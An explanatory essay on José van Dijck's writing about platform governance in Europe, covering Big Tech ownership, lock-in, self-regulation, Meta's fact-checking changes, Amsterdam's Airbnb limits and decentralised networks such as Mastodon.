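# José van Dijck on governing digital societies: private platforms and public values

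## What does the article argue, and why does it matter who owns the platforms?

José van Dijck is a Dutch scholar of media and digital society. In her four-page article *Governing digital societies* (*Computer Law & Security Review*, 2020), she argues that European societies have come to depend on online platforms that five American companies own and run on commercial principles. She thinks Europe should govern these platforms by public values, meaning what a society wants its institutions and technology to protect, such as privacy and democratic control.

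Van Dijck has been a professor at Utrecht University since 2017. According to her Utrecht staff page, *Prof. dr. José van Dijck*, she was the first woman to lead the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, from 2015 to 2018, and won the Spinoza Prize, the country's highest academic award, in 2021. The article draws on *The Platform Society* (2018), her book with Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal, which examines platforms in news, urban transport, health and education.

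In the abstract of *Governing digital societies*, Van Dijck describes a decade of "platform euphoria" that ended in a "techlash", a public backlash against big technology firms. Disinformation and hate speech had spread through YouTube, Twitter and Facebook, and critics accused the companies of evading tax and undermining labour law. The Cambridge Analytica affair of March 2018 came to symbolise the period. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Shares Recover From Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018).

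### From shared services to private rules

In *Governing trust in European platform societies* (2021), van Dijck repeats the book's definition of platforms as "programmable architectures designed to organize interactions between users online". Because platforms are programmable, outsiders can build their own services on them, on terms that the owner sets.

Infrastructural platforms are the services on which others depend: cloud storage, search, app stores, login, payment, maps and advertising. The Big Five are Google (Alphabet), Amazon, Facebook (Meta), Apple and Microsoft. In the 2020 article, van Dijck says they operate about seventy infrastructural platforms. In *Reflections on creating responsible digital societies in Europe*, a 2018 essay for Malmö University, she put the number at about one hundred. Neither number is a firm count, since she also called the ecosystem a moving target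 in that essay.

Sectoral platforms serve a single area of life, such as health or transport. The Big Five own some of them, while start-ups, older firms and public bodies own others. Plantin (2018) explains in *Review essay*, a review of the book, that sectoral platforms generally rely on the infrastructural ones for app stores, computing capacity or data. For example, a taxi app reaches its passengers through Apple's or Google's store, no matter who owns the app.

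Data travel the other way, from the sectors to the infrastructure. The book describes this flow through three mechanisms. Datafication systematically captures what users do, commodification turns that activity into something a company can trade, and selection uses the results to decide which content or services each user sees. A company with platforms at both levels can combine data streams that the owner of a single app never sees together.

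Users get locked in because services from one owner work smoothly with each other and less well with anyone else's. Van Dijck describes the result as "walled gardens" that users can leave only with great difficulty. Once enough people are inside, the owner gains what she calls rule-setting power. App developers who want to reach smartphone users have to accept the technical and economic conditions that Apple and Google, rather than a parliament, set for their stores, often with no chance of arbitration or an outside audit.

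Kerssens and van Dijck (2021), in *The platformization of primary education in The Netherlands*, explain why Google's education software appeals to Dutch primary schools. The schools had accumulated teaching apps, pupil-tracking systems and administrative programs from many suppliers, and these often worked badly together. Some Dutch firms began to sell integrated systems, but Google could add layers that they could not: the Chromebook laptop, its operating system, the login, and the cloud that stores and analyses the data. A school that adopts Google's software gets a system that works, but the data children generate in a public classroom then flow through one company's products at every stage. To change supplier later, the school might have to replace its laptops, login system and stored work together.

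Kerssens and van Dijck call this arrangement intraoperability, in which one owner controls the connected platforms. Its opposite is interoperability, in which separate suppliers agree on standards for exchanging data. The difference matters because teachers have good reason to want connected systems, and interoperability could provide these without a single owner.

Kerssens and van Dijck cite newspaper estimates that Google had seventy per cent of the Dutch primary-school market, and Dutch primary and secondary schools bought 170,000 Chromebooks in 2018 alone. These figures date from 2019 and 2020. The researchers' own survey recorded which products schools used but not how intensively, so it is better evidence of how the products fit together than of how many schools are unable to stop using them.

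Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck (2019), in *Platformisation*, define platformization as the penetration of platforms' infrastructures, economic processes and forms of governance into different economic sectors and spheres of life. For example, a school that acquires a platform's software also takes on rules about data and access that it had no part in writing.

### A tree with a thick trunk

Soon after the article, in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2021), van Dijck drew the platform ecosystem as a tree. The full argument also appeared in Portuguese as *Ver a Floresta por suas Árvores* (2022). Cables, chips and data centres are the roots, and sectors such as health and education are the branches. The trunk between them holds search, login, payment, app stores and social networks, which are most of what she had earlier called infrastructural platforms. She observes that the Big Five dominate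 the trunk and that states and non-profit bodies have almost no presence there, and she names three dynamics that thicken it.

Vertical integration means one company controls successive layers, so data can pass from device to app to cloud without leaving its control. The school with its Chromebooks is van Dijck's own example. Apple Pay is another. When she wrote, Apple reserved the iPhone's payment chip for its own service, so rival services could not use hardware their customers had already bought.

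Infrastructuralization is the process by which a service that people once chose becomes one they can hardly avoid. A company that wants to sell to a mass market needs Amazon, and a group that wants to reach a very large audience needs Facebook. The companies also depend on one another. Van Dijck notes that Apple's iCloud ran on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, while Facebook relied on Apple and Google to carry its apps. The companies coordinate as well as compete, and regulators who examine them one at a time easily miss the coordination.

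Cross-sectorization happens when a company expands into several areas of life and can combine what it learns in each. In 2018 Amazon, already a retailer and a cloud provider, launched software for searching medical records and bought the pharmacy company PillPack. It could in principle link a customer's shopping to their prescriptions. Van Dijck says the structure makes this possible, but gives no evidence that Amazon had done so.

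Miconi (2020), reviewing *The Platform Society*, objects to grouping the five firms together, because "Big Five" is a journalistic expression and the companies make their money in different ways. Data are central to some of them, but Amazon uses data mostly for market profiling, and Apple, which Miconi regards as basically an industrial company, has its core business elsewhere. This objection counts against any theory that explains everything through data. It is less of a problem for van Dijck's tree metaphor, because Apple controls access to iPhone users whether it earns its money from data or from phones. Miconi's other complaint, that the book pays very little attention to labour, is harder to answer. Van Dijck lists the undermining of labour law among the causes of the techlash, but the mechanisms she describes work through data and explain little about couriers' wages.

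### The Rhineland model

Van Dijck objects to this ownership on political as well as economic grounds. She measures the ecosystem against the Rhineland model, a Western European ideal in which an active state helps to balance market, state and civil society. Civil society means organised groups that are neither state nor business, such as unions, charities and associations. In the Malmö essay, she names the Netherlands and Sweden as countries that favour the model.

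As Kerssens and van Dijck describe it, Dutch primary education comes close to the ideal. Taxes pay for the schools, which choose their own teaching methods. Commercial publishers compete to sell them materials, and the schools' collective organisations bargain for them and help them buy technology together. Each party has a role and some power to refuse. The schools' organisations can still bargain with Google, but over a bundle that schools cannot easily separate.

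Van Dijck finds that the state and civil society are underrepresented in the platform economy as a whole. American companies built their ecosystem around market values, and it leaves hardly any public space online. The Chinese ecosystem would suit Europe no better, because the state controls the companies. Europe had few major platforms of its own. In 2018 she reported that 15 per cent of the largest platform companies were headquartered in Europe, against 36 per cent in North America and 47 per cent in Asia, and that Spotify was the only major European platform in the world's top fifty.

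Private and foreign ownership raise different problems, though van Dijck tends to treat them together. A company that supplies a country's schools with login and storage has commercial interests wherever it is based. Foreign ownership adds a second problem, which van Dijck describes in the essay on trust. European states rely on the systems of companies that American and Chinese authorities regulate. A European technology giant would remove much of this second problem but could leave the imbalance between market, state and civil society unchanged. The Rhineland argument is therefore mainly about private power. Van Dijck concedes that the Rhineland model will be hard to reinvent on an architecture that others have already built.

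### Jealousy, trust and the cost of rules

Van Dijck reports that Silicon Valley's chief executives attribute Europe's interest in regulation to jealousy and see it as "cracking down" on American companies. Her example is the investor Peter Thiel, who made the charge in March 2018. On this view, Europe failed to build successful platforms and now punishes those who did, hampering innovation.

She answers the same objection in the 2020 article by arguing that a strategy based on public values is an economic asset, because "a loss of public trust is ultimately a loss of business value". In the Malmö essay she supported this with an estimate that Facebook lost between 35 and 80 billion dollars in market value after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but she does not include the figure in the 2020 article.

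It would not have helped her much, because the loss was short-lived. Associated Press' *Facebook Shares Bounce Back To Pre-Scandal level* (2018) reported that the shares fell 13 per cent on the news and regained their earlier level within eight weeks. According to Bloomberg, they closed at 185.09 dollars on 16 March, just before the story broke, and reached 185.25 dollars on the day of the recovery in May. Facebook also reported a 49 per cent rise in first-quarter revenue, though most of that quarter had passed before the scandal. The recovery came well over a year before van Dijck published the article.

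Van Dijck's own account of lock-in suggests why investors could relax so soon. People who distrust Facebook but cannot leave without losing contact with their friends keep using it, and advertisers keep paying to reach them. Distrust makes a company lose business only if its customers have alternatives, and in van Dijck's description of the ecosystem they mostly do not. Her analysis of platform power therefore weakens her warning to the companies.

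The reply can also be read more broadly, to mean that the value at stake belongs to society. Van Dijck cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato for the view that public value is part of a nation's economic strength. Facebook's share price doesn't refute that view, but the view does raise the question of how much the rules cost the European economy, and van Dijck's critics have figures on that.

Guinea and Sharma, in *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, a 2025 brief for the think tank ECIPE, argue that regulation restricts Europe's use of digital technology and so holds back its productivity. They count nearly one hundred EU laws on technology. Their best evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. They cite research showing that, two years later, European firms stored on average 26 per cent less data than American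 firms and had cut their computation by 15 per cent relative to them. Other research found that the number of new apps entering the market fell by half and that the law favoured older and larger companies.

A privacy law is supposed to make firms keep less personal data, so the fall in storage is partly an intended result. The missing apps are a loss, since some would presumably have been useful. The shift towards large companies should trouble van Dijck most, because a rule that protects privacy may also entrench the firms whose power she wants to check.

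The brief is weaker on the laws that most directly concern platforms. Guinea and Sharma concede that the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act are too recent for empirical evidence, so they infer the laws' effects from a conceptual model. Their compliance figures include a projection of 43 to 71 billion euros a year for the first two acts, and an estimate by European technology companies that compliance may take up 30 per cent of their resources. Those companies have an obvious interest in a high figure. The brief also names insufficient investment as the chief reason Europe's technology sector contributes less to growth than America's, which makes regulation one cause among several.

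So the economic case shows that at least one major European law had costs, but not that they exceeded the benefits, which Guinea and Sharma do not try to measure. Van Dijck offers no measurements to support her claim that public values are an economic asset. She would have to show that rules of this kind raise trust, that people and firms who trust digital services use them more or invest more in them, and that the gain outweighs the money spent on compliance and the loss of apps that were never launched. She could have argued instead that democratic control of schools, hospitals and public debate is worth having even if it makes Europe somewhat poorer. That would answer Thiel without promising business value, but she would then have to say how much poorer Europe should be willing to become.

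## Why not let the companies regulate themselves?

In the 2020 article, van Dijck gives four reasons for distrusting self-regulation, in which companies would protect public values without new laws by writing, applying and checking the rules for their own platforms. Platform companies have called themselves mere connectors to escape the rules of the sectors they entered. Outsiders cannot check their systems because the companies treat them as trade secrets. Their business model rewards things other than the public interest. They want the trust that people give to institutions without accepting the same accountability. She concludes that governance "cannot be left to companies alone".

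The word "alone" limits van Dijck's claim, since it leaves companies a part in governing platforms. To refute her, a defender of self-regulation would have to show that nobody else is needed, which is much harder than showing that companies are useful.

### The connector claim

Facebook denied being a media company, and Uber denied being a transport company. For Uber, the label had legal consequences. In 2014 an association of Barcelona taxi drivers sued Uber for unfair competition, because neither the company nor its drivers held the licences the city's taxi rules required. Uber argued that it was a computer services business, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2017). If so, EU e-commerce rules would have shielded it from the charge.

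The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this description in *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017). It found that Uber organised the general operation of the service, that drivers and passengers could not do without the app, and that the company had "decisive influence" over the drivers' conditions. The court therefore classed the service as transport, which member states may regulate. According to Agence Europe, Uber replied that the ruling changed nothing in most EU countries, where it already operated under transport law.

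The same court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, accepted the connector claim from Airbnb in *Airbnb Ireland* in December 2019, a month after van Dijck's article appeared online. A French tourism association wanted Airbnb to hold an estate agent's licence. The judges noted that hosts and guests had many other ways to find each other, and they saw no evidence in the file that Airbnb set or capped the rents. The two rulings support a narrower version of van Dijck's premise, that the connector label is an evasion when the company also controls the service. Facebook is a mixed case by that test, because its users write the posts but the company uses algorithms to select which ones people see.

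### Liability for what users post

US law also gives social media companies a connector rule. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts there. A newspaper can be liable for printing a defamatory letter, but Facebook is generally not liable when a user posts the same letter. The rule in *47 USCS § 230* appears under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking, and one of the statute's stated aims is to remove disincentives to filtering technology. Congress deliberately encouraged self-regulation because it wanted services to be able to moderate without becoming liable for everything they missed.

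The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Section 230* (2025) defends the rule as protection for users, because people without much money or technical skill can speak online only if someone is willing to host them. The rule covers email and small forums as well as Facebook.

In her 2021 essay on trust, van Dijck calls the legal position of platforms a "global loophole" and attributes the European part of it to a "Digital Market Directive". She appears to mean the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. No EU law is called the "Digital Market Directive", and the similarly named Digital Markets Act deals with market power and was only a proposal when she wrote.

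The directive, available on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, sets a condition that Section 230 lacks. A company that stores users' material escapes liability only if it does not know that the material is illegal, or removes it quickly once it does. Courts can still order the company to end an infringement. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users post, but they must encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

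"Loophole" is therefore a poor word for exemptions that legislators adopted deliberately, and in Europe with conditions. Van Dijck also goes too far when she writes in the essay that platforms remain "unscathed" by legal sanctions. In *The recursivity of internet governance research*, she and Rieder mention the substantial fines that the European Commission imposed on Google for anti-competitive behaviour.

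Her better argument is that the exemption no longer suits what the companies have become. Van de Kerkhof makes the same argument in an article on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lawyers generally read as leaving the exemption unchanged. He wants it narrowed because hosting companies have become key infrastructure for public debate and now run sophisticated moderation systems. Narrowing it would do little about disinformation, though, since much of it is legal.

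### What an outsider would need to know

Van Dijck reports Facebook's claim that it automatically filters out over 95 per cent of messages containing hate speech and disinformation, but she gives no source. The figure could be the share of all harmful messages that Facebook removes, or the share of removed messages that software found before any user complained.

Suppose that users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 1,000 of them, 950 of which its software found first. Facebook could truthfully report 95 per cent on the second measure while nine-tenths of the hateful messages stayed online.

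To verify the claim, an outsider would need a random sample of all messages, including those that Facebook left up, and independent reviewers to judge them against a published definition. Judging disinformation would take longer, because the reviewers would first have to establish what was true.

They would also have to count wrong removals, because a company could advertise how many hateful messages its filter removes without mentioning how many innocent ones it removes. In a million messages of which one in a thousand is hateful, a filter that catches 95 per cent of the hateful ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would remove 950 hateful messages and 9,990 innocent ones.

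Facebook could supply such a sample without publishing its algorithms, so trade secrecy is a weaker excuse than it seems. A company may have good reason to hide how a filter works from spammers, but much less reason to hide its error rate from an auditor. The lack of data is also a problem for the companies' critics. Some American conservatives accuse platforms of political bias, but researchers don't have the data to determine whether they are right, according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025).

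Outsiders also cannot easily tell how far the business model is to blame. Van Dijck cites a 2020 EU report by Lewandowsky and colleagues that attributes disinformation partly to companies' competition for attention. OPB mentions research in which far-right sources known for misinformation drew more engagement on Facebook than other far-right sources did. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, whatever keeps them there. Yet van Dijck also reports that pressure from advertisers, as well as governments, made the companies expand their filtering. Filtering is therefore sometimes in a company's commercial interest, but the public cannot rely on that.

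### Two models of trust

The 2021 essay contrasts two models to explain van Dijck's fourth reason, trust without accountability. In the institutional-professional model, people trust organisations that follow professional norms and answer publicly for what they do. Newspaper editors select stories by established routines, and the newspaper is liable for its content. In the computational-corporate model, commercially driven algorithms select the news and personal data determine who receives it. A reader who receives a false story has no editor to complain to and cannot find out why it appeared.

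Van Dijck argues that companies also gain trust by associating with the older institutions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter worked with the World Health Organization and national governments to direct users to official information. This could make the platforms seem more authoritative, although they had not accepted the outside scrutiny that public institutions face.

Newspapers sell advertising too, and van Dijck concedes that public values have never prevailed over commercial ones in capitalist societies. The two models therefore differ mainly in who answers for mistakes, and less in their motives. She ends the essay by suggesting that the models may merge into a "distributed model of trust", and that helping citizens judge trustworthiness may work better than expanding formal accountability systems. The second suggestion fits badly with her complaint about secrecy,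 because citizens cannot judge a filter if nobody outside the company knows its error rate.

### The case for voluntary rules

A company can change its rules in days, while a law may take years, and its engineers know the system better than any regulator. The more serious argument for self-regulation is that it keeps the state out of decisions about speech. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 made social networks with more than two million German users liable for failing to remove illegal content quickly. A company that can be penalized for leaving a post up but not for deleting it has a reason to delete anything that looks doubtful.

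Gorwa's *The platform governance triangle* (2019) describes a voluntary scheme that did some good. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, to deal with government demands for takedowns and user data. The founders kept governments out. Google began publishing figures on takedown requests in 2010, and Facebook did the same in 2013, after joining the initiative. Such reports became standard in the industry. However, the initiative publishes only the most general results of its audits. It also began while Congress was considering a bill to regulate the companies' conduct abroad.

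Gorwa's other cases make self-regulation look worse. Companies can act quickly but do not always do so. Twitter had no policy against hate speech until the end of 2015, despite years of complaints about abuse. Self-regulation also does not guarantee distance from the state. The European Commission and the large platforms negotiated a voluntary code on hate speech under the threat of legislation and without civil society. Governments could thus get posts removed without passing a law that a parliament would have had to debate.

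Gorwa therefore looks for mixed arrangements. His triangle, adapted from the political scientists Abbott and Snidal, has states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at its corners, and he places each scheme according to how much influence each group has over it. Effective regulation needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the ability to carry out decisions. NGOs can be independent and representative, but they cannot change a platform, while the firms that can change it have to make a profit. States can punish firms but rely on the firms' managers to put the rules into practice.

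No group has everything that regulation requires, and Gorwa reports that schemes dominated by one group rarely achieve meaningful reform. This supports van Dijck's view that regulation should not be left to companies "alone", and it is an equally strong reason not to leave it to governments alone.

Mixed schemes can also fail. When NGOs and firms set up the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993 to certify sustainable timber, a group of companies soon launched a rival label that suited them better. Gorwa also cites experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggesting that voluntary commitments can weaken support for binding rules. Van Dijck and Rieder, who edited the journal issue that included Gorwa's article, stress that the triangle is unbalanced because civil society is badly underrepresented.

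### What Meta did with its commitments

Meta, Facebook's parent company, used to share some of the work with outside fact-checkers in the United States. According to PolitiFact, one of these partners, Meta flagged posts for them to consider. The partners chose which claims to check by their own editorial standards, did the reporting and rated the claims. Meta then showed false or misleading posts to fewer people and notified users who had shared them. The partners had independence and expertise, but Meta decided how to act on their ratings.

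Meta also controlled whether its fact-checking programme continued. In January 2025 it announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and switch to Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. OPB reported that Donald Trump, then president-elect, answered "Probably" when asked whether Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was responding to Trump's past threats. Trump had an interest in taking the credit, so his answer does not establish Zuckerberg's motive, but it is a reason not to assume that self-regulation keeps politicians from influencing companies' decisions.

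Meta's decision to drop fact-checking shows that a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, though it does not prove that fact-checking was better than its replacement. A defender could say that Meta was right to be flexible and drop a policy it thought mistaken. Senator Rand Paul welcomed the change as a win for free speech, and a law requiring fact-checks would have given the state a role in deciding what is true.

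Meta's figures do not show how well the replacement works. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes after a year and a half, and that over 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. That is about one note for every 28 contributors. The ratio is low partly because Meta publishes a note only when people from different political camps agree on it. The figures do not include how many misleading posts went without a note, or how long readers waited for one.

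In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries. Loupia (2026) reports in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* that fact-checking continues there during the test and that the public cannot yet see the notes. Meta's Oversight Board has warned that notes are not a sufficient replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

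Zuckerberg proposed the Board in 2018 as an independent body to which users could appeal Meta's content decisions. Before it existed, Gorwa predicted that it might be another example of the industry regulating itself, and argued that such bodies need to give real power to NGOs rather than to hand-picked sympathisers.

The Board has been more critical than that fear implied. In its 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it overruled Meta and found that a deepfake containing hate speech against refugees should come down. In October, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. Meta had removed an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Trump, before the midterm elections, and had wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's President Lula during his election campaign.

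Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches while critics alleged suppression. A few prominent mistakes do not show how often Meta errs overall, but even the company's own review body, the Oversight Board, could not explain why Meta had taken so long to correct the No Kings error.

After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to build a measurable framework for judging its election work. By October 2026, Meta was still citing totals such as accounts removed and had published no measure of whether its enforcement worked. The Board can overrule Meta on a post, but it cannot compel the company to publish an error rate. A legislature could require that without deciding which posts stay up. This would answer much of the censorship objection, though officials could still use the figures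 to pressure the company informally.

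## Which public values count, and what should governments, companies and citizens each do?

In the 2020 article, van Dijck sorts the public values that platforms should uphold into two groups. Privacy, security, accuracy and transparency concern the internet itself, for example how an app stores its users' data. The wider group concerns society: democratic control, a level playing field for businesses, non-discrimination, fair taxation and labour, and clarity about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

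A platform can do well on one group of values and badly on the other. A taxi app might encrypt its customers' data and show accurate prices while underpaying its drivers. Van Dijck recounts in the 2021 essay on trust that early debate about the platform economy concentrated on privacy, security and accuracy, which protect individual consumers. Collective values received more attention later, as platforms reached deeper into society. Her groups are loose, though, and in that essay she counts transparency among the collective values.

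In the Malmö essay, van Dijck explains that schools, hospitals, city councils, national governments and the EU all dispute and negotiate public values, and that each sets its own priorities. *Governing the Digital Society* (van Dijck, van Es and colleagues, 2025) names some values that conflict, such as privacy and security, or fairness and efficiency. Van Dijck therefore advises institutions to spell out their values before negotiating with a platform. An institution that doesn't will probably end up bargaining over the supplier's terms.

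### Airbnb in Amsterdam

In *Reframing platform power*, Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell (2019) mention Amsterdam and Barcelona as cities that were designing policies for negotiating with companies such as Airbnb. In Amsterdam, residents who earned money by letting their homes to tourists shared Airbnb's interest. Their neighbours wanted quiet, and other people needed homes to rent. The council had to weigh residents' income and freedom to use their own homes against housing and a liveable neighbourhood.

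Amsterdam and Airbnb began with a deal in which Airbnb agreed to enforce the city's limit of 60 nights a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam, Airbnb agree new deal to stop illegal rentals* (2016). Homes that reached the limit would disappear from the site until the following year. Smith's *Airbnb Is Appeasing City Regulators With Rental Limits* (2016) reported that Airbnb had never imposed such limits before. The deal suited the city because Airbnb could easily count the nights booked on its own site, though not those booked through a competitor.

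In 2019 Amsterdam cut its limit on holiday rentals to 30 nights a year, according to IamExpat's *Amsterdam to introduce stricter 15-night per year limit for holiday rentals*. Talks with Airbnb and other rental sites about enforcing the limit failed that February, DutchNews.nl reported in *Amsterdam fails to reach deal with Airbnb on holiday rental rules* (2019). The city later required owners to register with the council by October 2021. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that Airbnb's Amsterdam listings fell from 16,648 in March to 2,924 in early October.

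That fall exaggerates the lasting effect. Kramer (2025), a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit, reports that short-term rentals of all kinds in the city totalled 2.7 million nights in 2018, about 550,000 in 2021 and 1.4 million in 2024. The pandemic helps to explain the low point, but the 2024 total was still only about half that of 2018. A shortage of visitors is unlikely to explain this, since a group of residents said in 2025 that they were suing the council over rising tourist numbers. The rules probably account for much of the difference.

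Since April 2026 the limit has been 15 nights in seven neighbourhoods of the centre and part of De Pijp. DutchNews.nl reported in *Amsterdam cuts Airbnb rentals again in seven city centre areas* (2025) that at least 30 per cent of locals in these areas considered tourism a problem, and that rental nights per 100 homes were far above the city average of 14. Airbnb objects in *Revisiting Amsterdam tourism policy for the benefit of Amsterdammers* that its guests account for only about 2 per cent of overnight stays in the centre, and that strict limits cost residents income. Both sets of figures could be right, because hotels may house most tourists while holiday rentals cause much of the nuisance inside residential buildings. The council went ahead after a consultation that drew 912 responses, nearly all of them from individuals.

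Amsterdam got its way mainly by making rules after negotiation failed. IamExpat describes an "escalation ladder", in which the city adds a stricter rule whenever the last one has too little effect. A three-year ban on holiday rentals is one possible next step. Van Dijck's idea of negotiating values therefore has to include threats and unilateral rules as well as agreements.

### Germany's 24-hour rule

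In van Dijck's German example, protection from hate speech conflicts with freedom of expression. The conflict involved the government, networks such as Facebook and Twitter, and their users, who might be targeted by hateful posts or have their own lawful posts wrongly deleted. Under the Network Enforcement Act, large networks had to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Helberger (2020), in *The Political Power of Platforms*, observes that the Act may have added little to the networks' existing duties under e-commerce law. The new elements were procedures and significant fines.

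Germany wanted illegal posts removed faster. It left the decision about each post to the companies, but gave them a day to make it and gave the government the power to punish them. Even a court can find it hard to tell satire from a criminal insult, so the short deadline gave companies more reason to delete doubtful posts, which put some legal ones at risk.

### Who does what

Van Dijck gives governments four roles: legislator, regulator, moderator and enforcer. Amsterdam has played all four by setting the night limits, supervising rentals through its register, seeking agreement with the rental sites and threatening fines. These roles are hard to combine. A moderator should be neutral, but the council was a party to the dispute because it had set itself a limit on tourist numbers.

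Governments also depend on the platforms they regulate. Helberger points out that the Dutch government communicates with citizens through Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp and Instagram. Van Dijck wants each country to write a national digital policy that turns general principles into specific conditions for negotiation, so that local councils do not have to invent their own each time a new platform arrives.

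Schools, hospitals and cities negotiate for themselves. Van Dijck suggests that hospitals pool their bargaining power and insist on negotiating public values before they adopt any commercial data-analysis system. To do this, an institution must first know which tools it already relies on. Bogaerts, van Dijck and Zuckerman describe a self-audit in *Creating PublicSpaces* called the Digital Power Wash, which the Dutch non-profit PublicSpaces developed. Institutions use it to document their dependence on tools that undermine their values, such as software that tracks the people they serve, and then look for replacements.

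In the 2019 article, van Dijck and colleagues give companies some credit for recognising their responsibilities. In July and August 2018, Apple, Google and Facebook removed podcasts, a channel and pages belonging to Infowars, the outlet of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Van Dijck and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies had begun to treat users as citizens as well as consumers. The removals are also a reason to worry about the companies' power, because they largely shut a publisher out of the main channels of public debate within weeks, without a decision by any court or parliament.

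Van Dijck is vaguer about civil society. She says Facebook can never solve disinformation alone and that universities, hospitals and civil society groups should help. In the Malmö essay, she praises Estonia and Sweden for involving state, market and civil society in technological innovation, but she does not describe what civil society groups did there or what power they had.

Citizens have little to do in the 2020 article, where governments and public institutions negotiate "on behalf of" them. In the 2021 essay, van Dijck describes them as "active agents" in shaping technology. One of her examples, from the media scholar Jo Pierson, is that users can switch from one messaging app to another. This is weak evidence that users have power, since van Dijck also says that leaving Facebook's services, which include WhatsApp and Messenger, carries "giant switching costs".

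Her example of Germany's Corona-Warn-App, a contact-tracing app from 2020, is better. The developers had to choose between a centralised and a decentralised data system, and the public worried about tracking health data through Apple's App Store. The debate happened while the design was still open, so objections could affect it. Amsterdam's residents went further by answering the consultation and threatening to sue the council, neither of which required them to give up an app.

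### What regulators should change

Van Dijck complains that the law treats public values separately. Competition law protects a level playing field, privacy law protects personal data, and consumer law and tax law cover other concerns. Her example in the Malmö essay is the fine that the European Commission imposed on Google in the summer of 2017, which the 2019 article misdates to 2016, for favouring its own shopping service over competitors in its search results. The fine dealt with that conduct in retail but not with the way Google's infrastructure locks in users across other sectors, such as the schools that use its laptops, login and cloud.

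In *Reframing platform power*, van Dijck and colleagues propose three shifts in how regulators think, including considering the wellbeing of citizens as well as the welfare of consumers. Competition authorities usually ask whether a company's conduct raises prices or reduces choice, and free school software may pass this test. Van Dijck and colleagues ask whether schoolchildren are customers at all, or a vulnerable group whose surroundings need special protection. They also ask whether a company may use what it learns from people's shopping to send them political advertisements.

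They also want regulators to examine the whole ecosystem instead of one company at a time. In December 2018 the *New York Times* revealed that Facebook had for years given Microsoft, Amazon, Spotify and other selected companies access to private user profiles. A regulator who measured only Facebook's share of social networking would miss these arrangements.

The third shift is from markets to infrastructure. Google handles about 90 per cent of searches in Europe and runs advertising services on which many small businesses depend. Van Dijck and colleagues suggest a "firewall" around the search engine. Google could keep its near-monopoly, but independent overseers would check how its algorithms select results and how it processes data. The researchers consider this less drastic than breaking up the company, though it would deeply affect Google's business. They leave the choice of legal instruments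 to others.

The wider test of citizen wellbeing would be harder to apply than a test based on prices, which a regulator can measure and a court can check. Because wellbeing has no agreed measure, officials would have more discretion and companies would have more to contest in court. The infrastructure proposal is easier to apply, because a regulator can establish how many businesses rely on a service and whether they have alternatives.

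### Values without a ranking

Van Dijck tells a city council to negotiate when privacy and security conflict, but she doesn't say which value should win. Sanders and van Dijck (2025) offer a method for such conflicts in *Decentralized Online Social Networks*. They discuss networks such as Mastodon, an alternative to Twitter that runs on thousands of independent servers. They divide the choice between centralised and decentralised networks, which public debate often treats as a choice between bad and good, into six smaller ones about software, protocols (the shared rules by which servers communicate), data servers, moderation, ownership and business model. Under their method, designers should ask which values are at stake in each choice and then explain their decisions to users.

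In 2019 Gab, a right-wing network known for extremist content, set up its own Mastodon server. Mastodon's open design allowed this, and there was no central login for excluding repeat offenders and no agreed set of principles. Supporters of Mastodon's communities later proposed a common covenant, which would give up some openness for safety.

Mastodon does not need to profile its users because it carries no advertising, but it also forgoes the income. According to Sanders and van Dijck, about 8,500 donors gave it some 30,000 euros a month, or roughly 3.50 euros each. That leaves little for improving security or making the service easier to use. Mastodon is also less decentralised than it looks, since research from 2019 found that three cloud providers hosted about two-thirds of its users.

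The method exposes conflicts without settling them, so two groups could work through all six choices and design opposite networks. Van Dijck would presumably accept this, because she expects communities to set different priorities. But Sanders and van Dijck note that most Western countries require networks to filter out illegal content, whatever their users prefer. Legislatures therefore rank some values in advance and leave the rest to negotiation, but van Dijck offers no rule for deciding which values legislatures should rank.

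### Bargaining with a stronger party

Cammaerts and Mansell (2020), in *Digital Platform Policy and Regulation*, object to the aim of balancing values. They argue that governments, companies and civil society tend to take the companies' business model for granted when they seek consensus, and discuss only how to limit the harm it does. Anyone who questions the commercial collection of data can then seem unreasonable. Critics of internet governance had already complained of "talking shops", and of talks in which civil society groups ended up favouring the values of the dominant companies or states.

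Cammaerts and Mansell prefer open disagreement. Following the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, they want opponents to regard each other as legitimate without expecting to agree. Every decision would be a temporary compromise that the losers may reopen. The parties could then ask whether companies should profit from hate speech at all, or whether governments should limit some uses of algorithms until outsiders can audit them. Cammaerts and Mansell still want an independent institution in which all the parties take part, but they don't specify its design in detail.

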